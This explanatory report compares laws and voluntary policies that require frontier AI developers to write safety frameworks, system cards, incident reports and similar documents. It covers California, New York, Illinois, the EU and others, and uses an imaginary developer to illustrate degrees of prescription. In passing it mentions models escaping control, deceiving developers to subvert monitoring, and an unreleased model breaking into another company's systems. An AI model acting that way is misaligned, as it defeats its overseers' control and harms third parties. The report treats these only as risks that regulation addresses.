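# Standardised Mandatory Governance Documents for Frontier AI Developers

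## Governance documents and the degrees of prescription

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer expert questions and operate a computer for a user. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI are among them. Lawmakers usually identify these companies by computing power and revenue. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) covers models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and places its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year.

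Frontier AI developers put in writing how they deal with severe risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or one that escapes its developer's control. A governance document is any document that binds or describes a developer's decisions about risk. Until 2025, companies decided for themselves whether to write one and what to put in it. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since made some of these documents compulsory, but how much of the text governments should determine remains an open question.

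### The documents

A safety framework is a company's standing document on how it assesses and limits severe risks. Most frameworks have what the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, calls an "if-then" structure, in which the company must add safeguards before going further if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous ability. Staff work from the framework, while regulators and outside researchers read it to learn what the company has promised. A company that breaks a voluntary framework decides the consequences itself. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy and reported four lapses, including a round of tests that finished three days late. It then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). California now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they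 publish or face civil penalties.

A system card covers a single model. The developer publishes it at release for customers, researchers and journalists, and includes test results, known limits and safeguards. The EU regulator receives a fuller version, called the model report. A system card contains more description than commitments, so a developer goes wrong mainly by describing something inaccurately. California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

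A periodic risk report assesses a company's models together as of one date. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic commits to publishing one every three to six months, covering its released models and some that only its staff use. Each report gives the company's view of how much risk remains after its safeguards and whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and a designated officer approve the report, the board receives it, and the company publishes a redacted version. If Anthropic's practice later departs from what a report describes, the company commits to tracking the change and disclosing it, generally in a later report.

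A developer files an incident report to tell the authorities that something has gone wrong, for example that it lost control of a model and the model injured someone. California exempts these reports from public-records requests. Developers there normally have 15 days to file, and filing late or not at all is illegal.

A corporate charter is a company's founding legal document and sets its purpose, its board and who controls it. Investors, directors and courts read it, and directors who ignore it risk a lawsuit. A charter contains no test results or thresholds, but it affects who makes the final decisions about them. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI, and a committee of the foundation's board oversees the company's safety decisions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no stake in the company, elects some of its directors.

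A model's code of conduct covers how the model behaves towards its users. Anthropic calls its code a constitution. OpenAI calls its code the Model Spec, and in October 2026 reorganised it around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Developers train models on these codes and publish them so that users can tell a fault from a deliberate choice. Breaches are common and are primarily defects in training. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's admission that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text.

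### From voluntary policies to statutes

METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023. Anthropic published the first one that September, and OpenAI (2023) followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which it called "a living document".

In May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon and China's Zhipu.ai, accepted the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), under which each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The frameworks would name the thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable without safeguards, explain how the company chose them, and describe how it would keep risk below them. If no safeguard could do this, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The companies also promised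 to make their practice public, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. The commitments listed topics for companies to address but had no legal force, and the governments set no penalties or thresholds. A company could define its own thresholds by a model's abilities, estimates of risk or the strength of its safeguards, as long as it was possible to assess whether a model had crossed them.

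Four more companies joined later, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve developers with published frameworks by December 2025. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research institute GovAI, the company frameworks served as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. California's first attempt, a stricter bill called SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Its successor, Senate Bill 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Even so, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk-management initiatives remained voluntary.

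Because of the statutes, a developer may now keep two frameworks. OpenAI wrote a *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European rules, and published it in May 2026 beside the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The two documents define severe harm differently. The Preparedness Framework defines it as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the Frontier Governance Framework includes California's figures of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic likewise calls its policy voluntary and handles legal duties that exceed it in separate documents. A legislature that prescribes the wording of a framework may therefore affect only the document written for legal compliance, and not the developer's own policy.

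### Five degrees of prescription

A state that wants governance documents can go to very different lengths.

1. **A duty to write and publish.** The document must exist, and the public must be able to read it.
2. **Required topics.** The law lists subjects that the document must address and leaves the answers to the developer.
3. **A common form.** A template fixes headings, order, units and definitions, so that a reader can compare documents line by line.
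4. **A minimum standard.** The law fixes what the document must commit the developer to, and anything weaker is inadequate.
5. **Prescribed text.** The state writes the passage and the developer adopts it.

State control increases down the list, but a later degree need not include the earlier ones. A common form governs only how a document is set out. Company accounts, for example, follow a common form, but a company may still report a loss in them. A minimum standard governs content and can apply to documents with different forms. A legislature can adopt either without the other, and arguments for one often don't support the other.

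A safety framework sets out what a company will do about a risk, while a charter determines who decides that and for whose benefit. The same degrees of prescription apply to charters. A state could require only that a developer publish its charter, or it could dictate the make-up of the board. It could also set strict standards for safety frameworks and leave charters alone.

Real laws do not always fit a single degree of prescription. California's legislators declared that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary, then enacted ten required topics for the safety framework with no template. On thresholds, a Californian developer need only describe how it defines and assesses them. The EU's code of practice, which METR quotes beside the Californian text, goes further by requiring signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, with at least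 one tier above the model's present level. This combines some elements of a common form and a minimum standard, but each company still chooses how high to set its tiers.

### One passage under each degree

Cyber-attack ability is a good test case because developers already write thresholds for it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classes a model as "High" if, for instance, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, and as "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A High rating requires safeguards before release, and a Critical rating requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

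OpenAI chose these levels and applies them itself. In August 2026 it had early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical, and another of its unreleased models had just broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, held back its largest planned run, and announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. By 1 September it had concluded, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra was Critical and that its new safeguards were sufficient for release. The degrees of prescription differ in how many of these judgements they would leave to the company.

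The passages below are an illustration. Alder is an imaginary developer, no legislature has enacted these rules, and the numbers are included only to show the differences.

Under a bare duty to write and publish, Alder's passage on cyber-attacks might read:

> Alder takes the risk of cyber-attacks seriously. Our security team reviews every new model before release and adds protections where it sees a need.

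Alder decided everything in this promise, including whether to mention cyber-attacks. Nobody outside the company could show that it had broken the promise, because the only test is what its own team thinks necessary.

Suppose the law now requires every framework to address two topics, the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous and the safeguards that follow:

> Alder treats a model as dangerous when it can carry out a complete attack on a well-defended company network without human help. Before we release such a model, we train it to refuse harmful requests, and we monitor accounts for misuse.

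The passage has a threshold and a consequence because the law required Alder to include both. Alder still decides where the threshold lies, how to test for it and which safeguards follow. A rival that waited to add safeguards until its model could black out a national power grid would also comply. "Well-defended" is undefined too, so two companies could publish this same sentence and mean different things.

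With a common form, the regulator supplies the headings and a standard test, here a set of 100 simulated networks:

| Heading in the template | Alder's entry |
|---|---|
| Networks breached at which the company treats a model as dangerous | 60 of 100 |
| Networks breached by its most capable model | 45 of 100 |
| Safeguards before staff use a dangerous model | None |
| Safeguards before release of a dangerous model | Refusal training; account monitoring |
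| Who decides | Chief executive |

Alder can no longer choose the unit or withhold its latest score. It can still choose the number 60, and "None" is a lawful entry. A reader can see at once that a rival with 20 in the first row has set a stricter threshold. The scores in the row below are harder to compare, since a company that gives its model poor tools or few attempts will record a lower score.

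A minimum standard could do without the template. Suppose the law provides that a developer must treat a model as dangerous at 30 breached networks at the latest, must then cut it off from the internet, and must obtain the approval of an independent evaluator, an outside body that checks the safeguards, before release:

> At Alder, we treat a model as dangerous once it breaches 25 of the 100 standard networks. From that day, staff use it only on machines with no internet connection. We release it only after an independent evaluator has confirmed that our safeguards work, and we publish the evaluator's findings.

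The old threshold of 60 would now be unlawful, and the model that scored 45 already exceeds the limit. Alder may be stricter than the law requires, as it is in setting its threshold at 25 and promising to publish the findings. It also chooses which safeguards to build and how to lay out the document.

With prescribed text, the state drafts the passage:

> The developer shall suspend training of any model that breaches 30 or more of the 100 standard networks. The developer shall resume training only after the regulator has certified that the safeguards in Schedule 2 are in operation.

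Every developer publishes these two sentences. Alder still decides how to engineer the safeguards and, before that, whether to train a model that is likely to reach 30. It cannot lower the number in the passage or replace a safeguard with one of its own that it believes is better. Comparing companies' documents would be pointless, so an outsider would have to look at their conduct instead.

People disagree about how much the law should prescribe. Some want the state to require documents on listed topics but let developers decide what to write. Others want government minimum standards, often with a common form, and some propose that the state prescribe the developer's charter. Some developers also support outside standards or oversight. OpenAI has called for international standards with shared definitions and agreed baselines for safeguards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous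 AI risks*, and Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to have the power to judge whether a developer's case for safety is adequate. The main points of dispute are whether outsiders learn more from uniform documents, whether required documents change what developers do, whether they better protect affected parties (people whom a model may harm although they never agreed to its developer's terms), and whether prescribed or self-written documents can keep up with the technology.

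## What current laws require developers to write

Legislators in California, New York and Illinois have specified only the topics a safety framework must cover. The European Union asks more of companies that sign its code of practice, and it requires a fixed template for one document, the public summary of a model's training data. None of the four legislatures prescribes a developer's wording or sets the test score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release.

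### California

Senate Bill 53 counts later fine-tuning as well as the first training run towards its threshold of 10^26 operations. A company that has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold is a frontier developer. If it also passed the $500 million revenue line in the previous calendar year, together with its affiliates, it is a large frontier developer, and only the large ones owe a safety framework. According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, the framework must describe how the company approaches:

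1. building national, international and industry standards into the framework;
2. the thresholds that show whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the tests for them;
3. the safeguards that follow from the test results;
4. a review of the tests and safeguards before the company releases a model or uses it extensively itself;
5. the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
6. updates to the framework, including how the company decides that a modified model needs a new report;
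7. the security of unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model;
8. spotting and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. internal governance that ensures staff carry all this out;
10. risks from the company's own use of its models, including a model that gets round oversight.

Developers have to describe their practices. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted in its analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. On that reading, a company that never uses outside testers can address the fifth topic by saying so. The first topic comes closest to imposing an outside standard, but a developer could probably comply by considering a national standard, rejecting it and explaining why.

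A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. As written, this allows a company to raise a danger threshold, release a model under the new threshold the same week, and give its reasons nearly a month later. Leaving the old version online in the meantime might count as a misleading statement, so a careful company would publish at once. The statute does not bar a company from weakening its framework, as long as it publishes a justification.

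Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. No frontier developer may make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers must also be truthful about whether they follow their own frameworks.

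The transparency report is California's legal counterpart to the system card. Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish one by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must state seven facts: the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the involvement of third-party evaluators and any other steps it took under its framework. Developers can put all of this in an ordinary system card. The seven facts are close to a standard form, but they are of little use to a reader worried about severe risks. The summaries would be more useful, though the statute sets no length, unit or layout for them.

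Developers also send two documents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) that are not made public. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer sends a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. The second document is the incident report, which comes closer to having a set form than any other document in the law. It must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether the event involved internal use. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes a portal that accepts both documents and also lets members of the public report incidents.

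The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. A developer must report the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or injury. Deception is the exception. Even if nobody is hurt, a developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers usually have 15 days to report an incident, but only 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

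A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a compliant document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to recover the penalty. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that skipped its transparency report would owe nothing under it. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the maximum for one violation is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The Assembly committee recorded that legislators responded to opponents' concerns about earlier drafts by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million and dropping a requirement for independent audits from 2030.

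### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the legislature agreed to amend it. The amendments brought the act into line with California's law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the two states' required frameworks and transparency reports as identical.

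California and New York require frameworks to cover the same ten topics, with a small difference in wording. A Californian framework describes how the developer "approaches" the topics, while the amending text published by the New York State Legislature requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. New York's Attorney General could use those words against a company that covered each topic in one sentence, but the act does not define "in detail", and a long framework can still contain weak commitments. New York's legislators also copied California's finding on standardised disclosure almost word for word and, like California's, enacted no template for the framework.

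New York's act differs slightly in coverage from California's SB 53. It applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, and it exempts universities (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026). A company that sells a model online to the whole country would find it hard to avoid coverage. New York also requires developers to report incidents much sooner, within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has.

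New York's larger departure from California is a new office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), inside the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates the state's banks and insurers. DIGIT receives incident reports and risk summaries, keeps a public list of registered developers and, from 2028, will publish a yearly report that can recommend changes to the RAISE Act. In September 2026 the governor announced DIGIT's first full-time hire, a deputy director for the act, according to the radio station WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*.

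New York has a common form for registering companies. No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which it must file "in the form and the manner prescribed by the office". DIGIT's registration portal opened on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The statement covers the company's names and addresses, three contact people and its owners. A privately held developer must list everyone who holds a stake of 5 per cent or more, or held one in the previous five years, while a publicly traded developer lists only holders of 50 per cent or more. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information materially changes, and it pays a share of the office's costs.

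The registration form therefore gives DIGIT uniform information about who owns and runs each developer. It contains no thresholds, test results or safeguards.

The quarterly summaries are more directly about risk. New York, like California, requires a large developer to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. DFS guidance requires these summaries within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide. Under California's law, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing, but in New York DIGIT must agree to the change. Neither statute specifies what a summary must contain, and both exempt the summaries from public-records requests.

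DIGIT can change some of this without new legislation. The act authorises it to make rules to implement the statute, and to consider further reporting or publication requirements where these would help safety and transparency. The act's examples are information after an incident, plans and protocols for sharing information, and sending safety frameworks to the office, since the act itself requires a company only to put its framework on its website. DIGIT could plausibly issue a template for the quarterly summary, and perhaps one for the framework. A rule capping a developer's danger threshold would be much harder to justify, since the power is about reporting and publication. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power, because its authority to make regulations under the state's statute covers mainly the federal incident-reporting rules that a developer may follow in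 place of the state's.

The state's governor has also launched a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, which will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review the frameworks that companies submit, according to the trade publication The Paypers. The law gives the centre's reviewers no test for whether a framework is adequate. They can point out that a topic is missing or thinly covered, or that a company has not followed its own framework, and they can publish other criticisms.

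The grounds for penalties are much the same as in California, and the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Attorney General brings these cases and announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. Separately, DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file its disclosure statement or correct false information in it.

### Illinois

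In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and update it every year. The summary in *IL SB0315*, on the legislation tracker LegiScan, lists familiar topics: risk assessment, safeguards, cybersecurity, internal governance, third-party evaluation and risks from internal use. The law also requires transparency reports and incident reports. Each large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance, a requirement that Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes as having "no analog in California or New York law".

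The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, when whistleblower protections and a duty to file a disclosure with the state begin. The framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same date for audits and suggests that developers use the interval to fit the audit into their existing compliance work for California and New York. Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026), a local news report written before the governor signed the act, had audits starting in 2027, so the two law firms' later date is safer to rely on.

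A developer must keep each unredacted audit report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years. It must also publish a redacted version and send copies to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General. Only the Attorney General can enforce the act. Penalties are the same as New York's, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a shift from transparency to verification, because regulators would no longer rely solely on documents that developers create. That is true of facts such as whether a company ran the tests it promised and whether the right people signed off the results. But a compliance audit measures a company against the law and its own commitments, and no state has set a minimum standard for those commitments. Suppose Alder, the imaginary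 developer whose framework treats a model as dangerous once it breaches 60 of 100 test networks, hires an auditor. The auditor can confirm that Alder ran the test properly and acted on the result, but has no reason to judge whether 60 is a sensible threshold, because that is a question of adequacy rather than compliance.

Davis Wright Tremaine considers the California, New York and Illinois laws together a de facto national standard, since the leading developers operate in all three states. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, describes the laws as apparently deliberately coordinated, with California covering transparency, New York adding an oversight office and Illinois adding the audit. It also finds that together they move American regulation towards something comparable to the EU's AI Act. *Toward a Federal Framework*,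 from the Washington research institute CSIS, likewise identifies an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, which bills in Michigan and Massachusetts also reflect. The EU's framework requirements are similar to the states', and the larger differences are in who receives the documents and what the regulator can do after reading them.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers every provider of a general-purpose AI model and adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and it sets no revenue threshold. The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025.

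Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation on matters such as the model's design, training process, data, computing power and energy use, and to give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Providers must also give a second set of documents to companies that build products on the model. Annexes to the act list the topics each set must cover. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from both sets unless the model has systemic risk. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires providers to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. These duties are broad minimum standards for conduct, and words such as "adequate" leave most of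 their content open.

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, fills in that content. Independent experts drafted it, and signing is voluntary. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk and requires signatories to write two main documents.

One of these documents is a safety and security framework. A signatory must consider four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For these risks, it must define the measurable tiers of capability described earlier, explain why it set them where it did, and describe the safeguards it will apply when a model reaches each tier. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has already reached. The signatory must send the AI Office an unredacted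 copy within five business days of adopting the framework. At least every 12 months, it must assess whether the framework is adequate and whether it has complied with the framework.

The other is the model report, which the company sends to the AI Office by the time it puts a model on the market. A company acting in good faith may be up to 15 business days late if it files an interim report on time. The model report describes the model and its expected behaviour, the risk assessment and the safeguards, and includes any reports from outside evaluators. It must also give the company's reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable. California requires developers to summarise their assessments and results in a transparency report, but not to argue that the model is safe enough to release.

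The code sets a minimum standard in two places. A signatory may proceed with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable, with a safety margin. It must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed or it searched early enough and found no suitable evaluator. In both cases the company keeps much of the discretion, because it sets the criteria for acceptable risk. A regulator who reads the company's full reasons can still challenge them.

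The public sees less than the AI Office does, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. In California, companies must publish the framework itself on their websites, with redactions allowed, and the state does not routinely receive a fuller copy.

The EU also has two forms, one of which is compulsory. The optional one is the Model Documentation Form in the code's transparency chapter, a table where a provider fills in the facts that Article 53 requires. Columns mark which entries go to the AI Office, to national authorities or to companies building on the model. Signatories may use the form or record the same information in another way.

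The Commission's template for the public summary of training content, issued in July 2025, applies to every provider, including those that have not signed the code and those with open-source models. It has three parts: general facts about the provider and model, a list of data sources, and an account of how the provider handled matters such as copyright and illegal content. The template fixes details that companies would otherwise decide for themselves. For example, providers must state the amount of training data within set ranges, and a large provider that collected data from the web must name the top 10 per cent of internet domains by the amount of content it took from them. Among the laws compared here, the template is the clearest example of a standardised governance document. It covers copyright and the origin of data, but not weapons, cyber-attacks or loss of control.

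Signing the code changes how a company proves that it complies with the act, but not its legal duties. A signatory can point to its adherence to the code, and the Commission has said it will focus on checking this. A company that has not signed must show by other adequate means that it complies, and should expect more requests for information. The Commission can also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance, which the act reserves for formal European standards. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

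The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a provider to comply or to reduce a serious systemic risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

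| Regime | Required topics | Common form | Minimum standard | Outside check | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Ten for the framework; summaries of risk assessments at release | Set fields for incident reports and basic model facts | None for content; the developer must follow its own framework | None compulsory | $1 million per violation |
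| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same ten, "in detail" | As in California, plus registration; DIGIT may add reporting rules | None for content; the developer must follow its own framework | Review by DIGIT and the Binghamton centre | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for registration failures |
| Illinois SB 315, framework and audits from January 2028 | Closely similar | Largely in line with the other two states | None for content | Yearly independent compliance audit | $1 million, then $3 million |
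| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Technical documentation listed in annexes | Compulsory template for the training-data summary | Broad duties to evaluate models and reduce systemic risk | The Commission can evaluate models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice, signatories only | Detailed contents for the framework and model report | Optional documentation form | Measurable tiers; no release unless the company finds the risk acceptable | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | As under the act; adherence can count in the company's favour |

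### China and South Korea

China prescribes the form of its safety filings and some of the pass marks. Under rules from 2023, a company must file a generative AI service that could influence public opinion with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering it to the public. The company completes a standard application form and attaches a security self-assessment and its test questions. A technical standard issued in 2024, TC260-003, lists 31 risks and requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In a sample of at least 1,000, at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The listed risks are mostly political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of personal rights, so regulators would learn little from a filing about whether a model could help to build a weapon. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to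 California's law. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must identify, assess and reduce risks over the model's whole life, run a system for handling safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The act contains no template, but it leaves the details of the submission to a notice from the minister, who could therefore set a common form without new legislation. Fines under the act are capped at 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose them for at least the first year.

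## The case for documents written by developers

Legislators in California, New York and Illinois chose to list the topics and leave the answers to the companies. Supporters of that choice want the state to require developers to publish a truthful document, but let them choose their own tests, thresholds and safeguards. Their case rests mainly on how little anyone yet knows about measuring severe risks from AI, and on the hope that regulators will learn from the published documents what a good rule would look like. It doesn't assume that companies are especially trustworthy.

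### Why leave the content to the companies?

Governor Gavin Newsom gave a version of this reasoning when he vetoed California's stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quotes his refusal to settle for a solution that was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then convened a working group of researchers, whose conclusions appear in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report took no position on any bill, but the committee describes Senate Bill 53 as an attempt to carry out the report's recommendations.

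The argument starts with the companies' expertise. They have the models, the unpublished test results and most of the people who know how to interpret them. Even the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants government standards, accepts in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that the labs have deep technical expertise. An official drafting a list of safeguards against cyber-attacks would have to start by asking the companies what works.

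This is only partly true of severe risks, though. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), points out that the federal government has classified intelligence and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence that no private company can replicate. A developer knows what its model can do, but the state may know better what a would-be attacker still lacks. For biological weapons, then, the argument from expertise supports joint work more than leaving the text to the company.

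The science of AI evaluation is also young, and Bommasani and colleagues cite its lack of rigour. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) argues against rigid government standards partly because evaluation methods go out of date "within months". Suppose a law set the danger threshold for cyber-attacks at 30 breached networks out of a standard set of 100. Once several models could breach all 100, the test would no longer distinguish between them. A developer could switch to a harder test within weeks, while a legislature might need a year or more.

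A poor rule can also outlast the reason for it. Bommasani and colleagues use the early internet to show how first choices about design and governance constrain later ones. If a statute prescribed a bad test, companies would hire staff and buy software to run it, auditors would train on it, and all of them would have a reason to keep it. But a permissive law can become entrenched too. New York and Illinois copied most of California's approach within a year. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that companies should assess risks early, which supports acting soon as much as it supports prescribing little.

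Finally, variety among developers' documents produces evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts too early may entrench ineffective policies, and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report presents SB 53 as a way out, because the law makes companies disclose what they do and so gives legislators something to work from. If a dozen developers use different thresholds and safeguards, regulators can see which ones work. For example, when OpenAI's rule for "Critical" models came under strain with Astra in August 2026, outsiders could follow the company's response and learn that it planned to revise the framework, because the rule was public. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, relies on a similar process when its members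 compare methods and publish technical reports on shared practice.

Catastrophes, however, will always be too rare for regulators to compare only twelve frameworks by their results, so most of the learning has to come from near misses. But California defines a reportable incident narrowly and keeps the reports confidential. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that the state will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

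### Trust but verify

Bommasani and colleagues sum up their approach as "trust but verify". The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and the state and other outsiders check what the companies say. To support these checks, the working group recommended whistleblower protections, reports of harmful events after release, and third-party evaluations. It also wanted legal protection for evaluators, so that companies could not sue them for testing models in good faith.

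California's law relies more on trust in developers than on verification. It includes whistleblower protections and incident reports but does not require any outside check. The legislature also did not adopt the working group's suggestion that policymakers develop clear standards for what companies publish. In September 2026 Newsom signed two further bills on verification. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), one sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

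Singer, Ziosi and colleagues count the level of detail required in frameworks among the early choices that will shape California's system for years. A large developer can owe up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to make vague promises. Alder, the imaginary developer, would be safer promising protections "where it sees a need" than naming a threshold of 60 networks. If officials demand more detail, they give the Attorney General something to enforce, but they may also make companies slower to change a test that no longer works, and may push them to publish information that would help an attacker. New York requires detail but doesn't define it, so its requirement only weakly offsets the incentive to be vague.

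The California Report and the Carnegie report overlap in authorship, so they are not independent support for the same idea. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the working group behind the California Report, helped write the Carnegie report, and has since joined Anthropic.

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI wants Congress to adopt what the three state laws have in common and then displace state law on the same risks. It calls this "reverse federalism". CSIS similarly describes the states as test beds, and notes that the heaviest proposals failed while more moderate ones became law. Under OpenAI's plan, companies would test for severe risks, add safeguards and explain why any remaining risk is appropriately managed. They would publish their own frameworks, and each year a large developer would hire an independent auditor to check that it had followed the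 law and its framework. The auditors would follow common standards.

The main federal addition is a compulsory test before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates AI models, would examine the most capable ones and recommend changes. It could not approve or block a release, and if CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The developer would have to publish the findings and say how it had responded.

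The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that such a test would bind companies only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It also warns about undefined terms. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber-attacks against critical infrastructure, officials have not settled which incidents it covers.

OpenAI writes that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards, yet its blueprint lets the company write the framework and decide whether to release. OpenAI's answer is that CAISI should build expertise first and take on new duties gradually. The working group reasons the same way, and OpenAI's plan has the same weakness, because it does not say when the government would take over the decision.

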